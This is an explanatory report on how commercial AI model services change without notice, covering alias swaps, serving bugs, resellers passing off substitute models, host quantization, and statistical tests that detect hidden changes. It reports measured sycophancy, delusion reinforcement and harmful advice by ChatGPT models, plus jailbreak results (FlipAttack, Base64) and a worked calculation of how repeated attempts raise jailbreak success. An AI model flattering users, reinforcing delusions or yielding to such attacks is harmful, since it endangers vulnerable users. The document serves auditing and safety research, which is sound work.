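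For the ChatGPT product, research assistants pasted the messages back and forth by hand, using new paid accounts and temporary chats so one conversation would not affect the next. For the API, a program sent the messages to chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest. Both names are aliases that OpenAI provides so developers can test the models used in ChatGPT.

Two research assistants graded each of the 1,120 replies for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The score is the total strength per reply, averaged over the 20 turns and then over the 14 conversations. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

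| Condition | All negative | All positive | Delusion reinforcement | Sycophancy | Referral to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, product | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.57 (0.71) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.02 (0.40) | 0.77 (0.26) | 1.50 (0.44) |
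| ChatGPT-5, product | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o scored 1.7 times as high for negative behaviour through the API as in the product, and about an eighth as high for positive behaviour. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as much in the product as through the API. The gap in negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, but the gap in negative behaviour is less than half its standard error and could easily be noise.

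The choice of interface also affects how much safer the newer model looks. From ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, negative behaviour fell by 85% through the API but by 69% in the product, so testing only the API would have overstated the improvement for ordinary users.

The cause of the gap for ChatGPT-4o is unclear. Kirgis and colleagues list possible differences in fine-tuning, system prompts, tools, numerical precision and safety filters. ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to a reasoning model may also have contributed, since the researchers found no indication that this happened through the API. If routing was active during their tests, some of the better replies credited to ChatGPT-4o in the product may have come from another model. The gap in delusion reinforcement and escalation narrowed as the conversations went on and had closed by about turn 15, so shorter conversations would probably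 have shown a larger difference between the interfaces.

### An API alias that reversed its behaviour

Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those for the same two aliases in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 came out. The August results came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. SpiralBench uses 30 opening messages, so the comparison included only the 14 that Kirgis and colleagues had also used. For this comparison, a dated snapshot of GPT-5 did the grading.

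In August, the model behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, positive behaviour outweighed negative. The model behind chatgpt-4o-latest scored about the same both times.

The stable ChatGPT-4o scores make the reversal more convincing, because they would probably have moved too if the simulated user or the grading had changed between August and October. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The paper describes the October gap as about as large as the August one, but the human grades for October, 5.05 against 1.95, give a ratio of only 2.6 to 1.

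The simplest explanation is new weights behind the alias, since OpenAI documents gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. But a new hidden prompt or filter could have had a similar effect, and two measurements cannot show when the change happened or whether it came in one step. Researchers who published the August result in October would have been describing a service that had since changed.

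The study is small. The 20 replies in a conversation depend on one another, so each condition has at most 14 independent observations, and the reversal rests on 14 conversations at each date. The mix of topics also matters, as it did with the prime numbers. In the product, ChatGPT-4o showed more negative than positive behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations, but the opposite in three of the five about mania or psychosis. Different opening messages could have changed the averages a good deal.

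The graders also agreed only moderately. The correlation between the two assistants' scores for individual replies was 0.41 for single behaviours and 0.52 when the researchers grouped the behaviours into positive and negative. Agreement was best for referral to help (0.68) and very poor for harmful advice (0.09), so the finding about referrals is more reliable than any finding about harmful advice. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5's grades than with the other assistant's. Still, the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

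Unlike the product conversations, the API requests went through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers. This added another layer that the researchers could not inspect. It probably does not explain the reversal, because the ChatGPT-4o requests in October took the same route and their results barely changed.

### DeepSeek's aliases and redirects

DeepSeek records alias updates more openly than most companies. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven successive models behind the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026. Two of the changes came on 22 and 29 September 2025. A researcher who used deepseek-chat for three weeks from the middle of that month would have collected data from three models, and could have mistaken the differences between them for an effect of whatever she was varying.

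A provider can change the model behind a name even when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek replaced the preview versions behind deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-pro with new weights on 31 July and 13 August 2026, respectively. It also changed the weights behind deepseek-flash on 17 October. The old and new deepseek-flash weights have the same architecture, tokenizer and prompt format, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model. DeepSeek has published both sets, so a researcher can run them side by side and attribute any difference to the weights. This would require a lot of hardware, since each set takes up about 510 gigabytes.

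Redirecting requests from one model to another is a bigger change. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, retired V4 Flash immediately, and sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the new model. Requests for the larger V4 Pro would also go to V4.1 Flash from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until a V4.1 Pro was ready, according to DeepSeek (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the plan the same day.

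The V4 Pro redirect never happened. According to the current change log, DeepSeek will keep V4 Pro available "in response to user demand", and Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) confirms that the company reversed the plan before the deadline. But the original announcement still contains the old plan. A researcher who relied on it might throw away good V4 Pro data from after 14 September, or wrongly attribute a difference to a redirect.

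The redirect of deepseek-v4-flash did take effect, and it replaced a model of 284 billion parameters with one of 552 billion and a new architecture. The planned one would have exchanged V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters for the same 552 billion. DeepSeek's own scores, which Yotta Labs collects, show what callers of each name could expect:

| Benchmark | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
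| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.8 | 42.7 | 36.8 |

DeepSeek told customers in an email that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key measures (posted by lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*). The table supports this for programming and agent tasks, but V4 Pro scores higher on both sets of academic questions. A redirect can therefore ruin a particular study even if it gives most paying customers a better model.

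DeepSeek's change log reports capability scores for these models but no refusal rates or jailbreak results. A researcher who had measured how often deepseek-v4-flash refused harmful requests on 9 September could not have predicted from DeepSeek's figures whether the model behind that name would refuse more or fewer on 11 September. To use the old model again, she would have had to run its weights herself or find another company that still hosted it.

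### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A service can also change when its operator has no intention of changing anything. Three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
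- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disrupted a step called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable next tokens so that the sampling code can choose among them.

According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

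An error like this can barely affect a benchmark and still spoil individual conversations. Suppose that the wrong server lowers the success rate on a task from 80% to 50%. If a share m of independent requests goes there, the average falls by

m × (80 − 50)

This is 0.24 points when m is 0.8%, far too little to notice, and 4.8 points when m is 16%. But in a study like that of Kirgis and colleagues, with 14 long conversations in each condition, sticky routing could have spoiled whole conversations. At the peak rate, the chance of at least one bad conversation among the 14 would be

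1 − 0.84¹⁴ ≈ 91%

On average about two of the 14 would be affected, enough to shift the result of a small study.

The extent of the problem depended on where customers bought access. According to the unofficial summary, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and below 0.0004% on Google's. Around 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If two teams had tested Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon, one directly through Anthropic and the other through Amazon, only the first would have been likely to encounter the fault.

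Anthropic found the faults hard to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different platforms, and users' complaints did not point to any single cause. Its first description was also incomplete. In a status notice from early September, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic mentioned a bug that affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. The dates and models do not quite match any of the three faults in the later account, so a researcher would have discarded different data depending on which description she had read.

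Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model. In *Anthropic*, a short post about the report, Willison quotes the company's reply that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this directly, though the detailed account of three separate bugs makes it more believable. Researchers' data from those weeks are equally damaged whether or not the company lowered quality on purpose.

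### Claude Code in spring 2026

Something similar happened again in March and April 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which affected the API:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default for how much the model reasons before answering | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
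| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about it in the program. The other two are more worrying for research because Anthropic missed them in its own tests. It tested the new instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. Later, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An outside team with a single benchmark would have had little chance of noticing such a small drop.

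The deletion bug could have produced convincing but false evidence of misalignment. Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made earlier choices, and users reported that it was forgetful and used tools oddly. Someone reading the log of such a session might see an agent abandon its plan and take a step it could not justify. That reader could easily conclude that the model was careless or hiding its reasons, when the software had deleted them.

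The instruction to write less, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, would have caused a different problem for researchers who monitor agents. They often read what Claude writes there for signs of what it intends, and for four days in April they would have had less to read, regardless of its intentions.

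## Resellers and third-party hosts

Many researchers reach a model through a company other than its developer. That company can make any of the changes described so far and a few more. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists several, including switching to a cheaper model and cutting off prompts or answers at a lower limit than the model's own.

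Unofficial resellers sell access to closed models such as GPT-5. They have no copy of the weights, so an honest reseller forwards each request to the developer's API under its own account, and the developer's filters and fallbacks still apply. Third-party hosts download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers, so requests never reach the developer.

People turn to resellers partly because OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. Resellers also accept local payment methods, and some charge less than the official price. Hosts are useful mainly because large models need expensive hardware. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that most users had to rely on a host for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because of its size. Routers such as OpenRouter are also convenient because one account gives access to dozens of models from different companies.

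### Unofficial resellers in published research

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "shadow APIs" to mean unofficial resellers that sell access under their own credentials and do not publish where they send requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter and official cloud platforms such as Azure.

To find these services, the team searched the code of 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these projects, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the same web addresses, collected new addresses from the code they found, and repeated this until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

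The 187 papers do not show how common the practice is, because the search followed known addresses. The figure of 21 out of 92 papers (23%) is a better indication, though it covers only papers with public code at two conferences. An address in the code does not prove that the published results were obtained through it. Zhang and colleagues withheld the papers' titles to protect the authors, so readers cannot tell which results are in doubt.

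Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 have since closed, so nobody can repeat an experiment that depended on them.

### An audit of three resellers

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they label A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (one per model at each service). The team sent the same prompts to the services and the official APIs, and averaged the results of three runs.

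Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most accuracy. On 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, it scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, it lost 40 to 43 points. GPT-5-mini stayed within about 1.3 points of its official score on the medical questions.

The team also ran a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models and names the closest match. The test identified 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) as a different model from the one advertised. The model that reseller H sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. What resellers A and H sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled the company's non-reasoning model.

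Some of the 11 failures are hard to explain as the substitution of a cheaper model. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model. For example, GPT-5-mini at H most closely matched the more expensive GPT-5, and a reseller would gain little from that swap. The test may have failed to distinguish closely related models, or the reseller may have redirected an old name to a newer model.

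For the GPT-5 endpoints at resellers A and E, the closest fingerprint match was GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion parameters, yet the endpoints' accuracy on competition mathematics was within 8 points of the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the real model on standard tests, but it seems unlikely that such a small model could come that close. The fingerprint test had to choose among about 60 models, and neither match was close, so the true model may not have been on the list. The resellers may also have sent different requests to different models. When the team tried the test on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, but that check covered only three substitutions. The 45.83% is therefore best read as the share of tests that failed, not the share of models that were swapped.

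The Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints lost the most accuracy, but all of them passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. This would explain the lower scores but not all the data. On competition mathematics, the model's token counts varied by thousands at all three resellers, as they did at Google, so it was apparently still reasoning at length on those problems. The three medical scores were also nearly identical (36.6% to 37.3% in the first run), which suggests a common cause such as a shared supplier or a default setting in shared software.

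### Jailbreak results through resellers

The team tested three models with four published jailbreak attacks, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table gives the results the paper reports in figures.

| Model and attack | Requests | Official service | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 (all three) |
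| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 (all three) |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 (A) |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 (A) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower at all three resellers under every attack. GPT-5-mini scored higher at reseller A under the Base64 attack but lower under FlipAttack. The differences for DeepSeek-Chat were smaller, and again some scores were higher and others lower.

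The evidence for the falls in score is much stronger than the evidence for the rises. If each score is treated as the share of answers that were harmful, the drop from 0.90 to 0.67 on 100 requests is about four times its standard error. The rise from 0.02 to 0.04 amounts to two more harmful answers out of 100, and the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 to two more out of 50. Either rise could easily be chance, even though the second is a fivefold increase.

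A harmfulness score that is too low makes the named model look safer than it is. Suppose a team tests a new defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller and measures a score of 0.67. If they compare this with a published 0.90 from the official service, the defence will seem to have reduced harmfulness by about a quarter, even if it did nothing.

A score that is too high makes an attack look stronger than it is. Other researchers who try the attack on the official service will fail to reproduce the result, and may conclude that the developer has patched the model. The original paper may also have warned the public about a weakness that the named model never had.

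A model can get a lower harmfulness score by failing at a harmful task as well as by refusing it. FlipAttack disguises the request so that the model has to decode it, and a model that decodes it badly will give a useless answer, which the judge scores as harmless. The same Gemini endpoints did badly on medical and legal questions, so they may have become less capable rather than more cautious. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would help distinguish the two explanations.

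### Divergence, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three easily confused claims. Divergence means that an endpoint's results differ from the official ones, which a wrong setting or a shortened prompt can cause. They report evidence of substitution only where the endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat such a match as support, not proof. They use "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model but its fingerprint matches another, and state that this does not establish the operator's intent.

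The fall from 0.90 to 0.67 shows divergence from the official service but does not prove that resellers serve fake models, because the endpoints were identified as the advertised model. The divergence is still enough to make the resellers' scores unusable as measurements of the official service.

A reseller's intent is especially hard to establish because the reseller may not know what it is selling. Reseller E buys from more than 54 suppliers and labels the origins of some as undisclosed.

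Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, and concluded that this "directly refutes" the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. But with so few endpoints, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

OpenRouter, a documented router, did better in a similar comparison. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool choices of nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with those of the same models on OpenAI's own API, and found no significant difference for any of them. This makes it somewhat less likely that OpenRouter distorted the API results of Kirgis and colleagues, though the nine models did not include the two aliases in that study.

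### How often hosts differ from the published weights

Companies that host open-weight models are easier to check because researchers can run the published weights themselves and compare the answers with the host's. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for 31 endpoints, covering four Llama models at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy.

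"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. These were all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. None were flagged at Azure, DeepInfra, Together or Anyscale. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its co-authors, co-founded Together. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that could alter the model's answers.

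Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been using the same model with a lower sampling temperature, which could explain why Gao and colleagues describe its answers as less varied in general. For example, when asked to continue a passage about a book, the original weights gave varied publication details, while all three Perplexity answers printed in the paper had the same publisher and year.

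In October 2026, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models by asking for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". Of these, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. Of the other four, one behaved like the claimed model with reasoning switched off, one was serving a different company's model, and two remain unresolved. One of the unresolved endpoints belongs to Mistral, which developed the model in question, so unexplained results are not limited to third-party hosts.

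The mismatch rates that Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 (35%) and Parikh reported in 2026 (4%) don't show a decline, because the two studies used different tests. Gao and colleagues tested whether an endpoint's answers had the same distribution as the original model's, while Parikh checked which known model they most resembled. An endpoint can serve the right model and still fail the first test. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed significantly, including 18 that he had identified as the claimed model.

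Equality tests can also be too sensitive for this purpose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the test by Gao and colleagues rejected three of five models when the only change was a system message containing a single space. It also rejected eight of nine real endpoints, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues' own test of tool choices rejected two. Some of the 11 endpoints flagged in 2024 may therefore have been serving the right weights with a slightly different prompt.

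### Gemma under the name of Llama

The one clear substitution in Parikh's audit was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its one-word answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4, and when asked its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three trials. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but the billing records also matched Gemma 4. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, exactly the counts for Gemma 4. Llama 4 Maverick divides text into tokens differently and uses 15, 40 and 21 for the same messages.

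Parikh reported this to the host, which did not address the token counts but replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint had disappeared from its list by 20 October. The evidence that the wrong model was running is strong, but it does not show whether the host knew.

Researchers could have received these answers without ever choosing that host. OpenRouter picks a host automatically unless the caller names one, and on the day of the audit it apparently sent four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick to the Gemma endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls such a mixture "dilution". If Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests and Gemma with 5%, a researcher with this mixture would measure

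0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

and would report a rate that belongs to neither model.

### How honest hosts can differ

Two hosts can use the same published model in good faith and still offer different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025 and listed numerical precision, context limits and added safety layers among the things that can vary between hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and found that the best and worst scores on AIME 2025 differed by 9.5 percentage points. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so the gap is about three questions and could be partly due to chance.

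Hosts have a strong reason to reduce the precision of a model's weights, a practice called quantization. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 203 at 4 bits, so the host needs far fewer processors. However, the host has to round the weights much more coarsely, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits.

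Moderate rounding often does little harm. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that 8-bit copies were nearly as good as the originals. In *AgentProv*, 8-bit copies of two models passed all three identity tests, while the results for 4-bit copies were mixed.

The effect on safety is less predictable. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that, before any attack, 4-bit and 16-bit copies of the small model Qwen3-4B differed by 8.22 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests, a net difference of 35 requests out of 426. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes weakened a model's tendency to refuse and sometimes strengthened it. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one study found that smaller models vary more in this respect than larger ones. Researchers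 therefore cannot correct for a host's precision by assuming that compression always makes a model less safe. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's model comparison site, also warns that some hosts do not disclose the precision they use.

Default prompts and chat templates can also differ between hosts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter reported a different number of input tokens than the official template would produce. Only nine consistently added text. The largest addition was 25 tokens, and five of the nine added a single token. In Parikh's audit, the Kimi K2.5 endpoint added 19 tokens, but nearly all of them disappeared when he sent his own system prompt, so this looks like an ordinary default prompt.

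A host can also use an outdated template. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Kimi K2 works best on the vLLM serving software with a later template update that affects tool use. A host that downloaded the model before the update could serve the genuine weights and still make an agent look incompetent.

Sampling settings matter particularly for jailbreak research. The temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Suppose that a model's answer depends on a single choice between refusing and complying, and that it favours refusal by a score of d. At temperature T, the chance of a refusal is

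1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With d = 2, the model refuses 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. If an attacker tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.881¹⁰ ≈ 72% at T = 1

1 − 0.982¹⁰ ≈ 17% at T = 0.5

If a host ignored the requested temperature and used 0.5, the same weights would look far more resistant. Real answers depend on many such choices, which can have a similar effect.

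Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the strange benchmark scores users reported. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says the company responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning on its own API. Moonshot later found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Such comparisons can be difficult even for a model's developer. *Apertus 1.5* reports the model's speed at five hosts but not the quality of its answers, because several hosts did not offer the type of access the benchmarks needed and rate limits slowed the rest.

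Hosts also choose whether a model reasons before it answers. Parikh found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of requests at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% at another, and never at the other three. A researcher studying whether the model reveals bad intentions in its reasoning would have had no reasoning to read at those three endpoints. At the endpoint with 38%, she might have thought the model was choosing when to show its reasoning.

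## Tests that detect a hidden change from outside

A researcher who cannot see inside a service can still compare its current answers with reference answers she trusts. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The reference answers may come from the same service at an earlier date, from the developer's own API, or from a copy of the model that she runs herself.

The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the test, both systems give each possible answer with the same probability. This extends the earlier condition for a faithful service.

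Models generate text partly at random, so even two samples from the same system will differ. The researcher therefore computes a statistic that measures how far apart the samples are, and works out how often chance alone would make it at least that large. This frequency is the p-value. If it falls below a threshold, usually 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis that the systems are the same. A false positive is a rejection when nothing has changed. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change that did happen.

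A null test measures how often a detection method gives false positives. The researcher repeatedly takes two samples from one unchanged system and compares them with the same test used on the live service. If far more than 5% of these comparisons end in a rejection, a rejection on the live service is weak evidence that it changed.

### Comparing whole answers

The test that Gao and colleagues used on Llama hosts, model equality testing, needs only the text of the answers. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two answers. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

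distance = (similarity within the reference) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

Suppose the reference answers to a prompt are "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers "a blue car" and "a blue van". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the two service answers. Of the four pairs that mix the systems, one matches in one position and the rest don't match at all, so the average is 0.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If both systems tended to give the same answers, the mixed pairs would match about as often as the others and the distance would be close to zero.

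To get a p-value, the researcher can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and sampled ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each. With these samples, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting copies of a model with lower precision or a watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, although the prompts were unrelated to code. Their audits of live services cost less than a dollar each.

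This test works on closed models if the reference is an earlier sample from the same API. The researcher must have collected that sample before the change, because she can no longer collect it once the provider has replaced the model.

Comparing answers position by position also makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the test rejected Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When they restored the space, the test rejected the model only 21% of the time.

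### Ranking answers against the published weights

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem but needs a local copy of the model. It works as follows:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once, and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score every answer by how predictable the local copy finds it. For each token in the answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear.
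3. Find where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones, as a percentile.
4. Check whether the 100 percentiles are evenly spread.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, each of its answers is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers, so the percentiles should be uniform. A service with a lower temperature would give more predictable answers, and the percentiles would bunch at one end. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles are from uniform.

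The team simulated services that sent between none and all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power, or detection rate, over these shares. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a useless one about 0.05 because of false positives. The rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 for models with a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies. It scored 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies, so it missed most of them. It could also detect fine-tuning on 500 examples before the first pass through them was complete.

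The result for hidden prompts matters most for safety research because it shows that a test can detect a provider's added text without asking the model to reveal it. However, these prompts were meant to change the model's whole character, and an added date or line about formatting would probably be harder to detect.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same three models on a different type of graphics processor. The rank test then rejected 6 to 9% of the time and the kernel test 8 to 14%, somewhat more than the nominal 5%. Some alarms on a live service may therefore be caused only by new hardware.

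### Watching a single token

Much shorter answers can be enough. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record these numbers. They repeat this several times now and several times later, and average the log-probability of each token in each period. The statistic is the average gap:

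S = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

The averages are needed because log-probabilities vary between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. Shuffling the samples again gives a p-value.

The letter "x" is unrelated to most changes a provider might make, but the method works because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities on every prompt. The team made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models and compared three ways of telling them from the originals. The score in the table is the chance that a test statistic from an altered copy exceeds one from an unchanged model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

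| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Kernel test on whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking was about 1,000 times cheaper than the kernel test, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Its lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its main advantage over them is lower cost. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which Anthropic named as one possible way to weaken Fable 5's answers, was hard for every method to detect. After one step, it had changed the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

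The team then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the true number of changes is unknown. The alarm had a very strict threshold, so false positives are unlikely, but it probably missed smaller changes.

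Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that does not need log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d, the earlier formula for refusals at temperature T also gives the probability that the model picks the higher-scoring one. Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.05. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to 51%, which is too small a change to notice. At T = 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99%, so a prompt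 that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces one. A prompt with one clearly most likely token gives the same answer before and after the update, so it does not reveal the change.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts to the service three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If a prompt's two answers remain equally likely, its three samples will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

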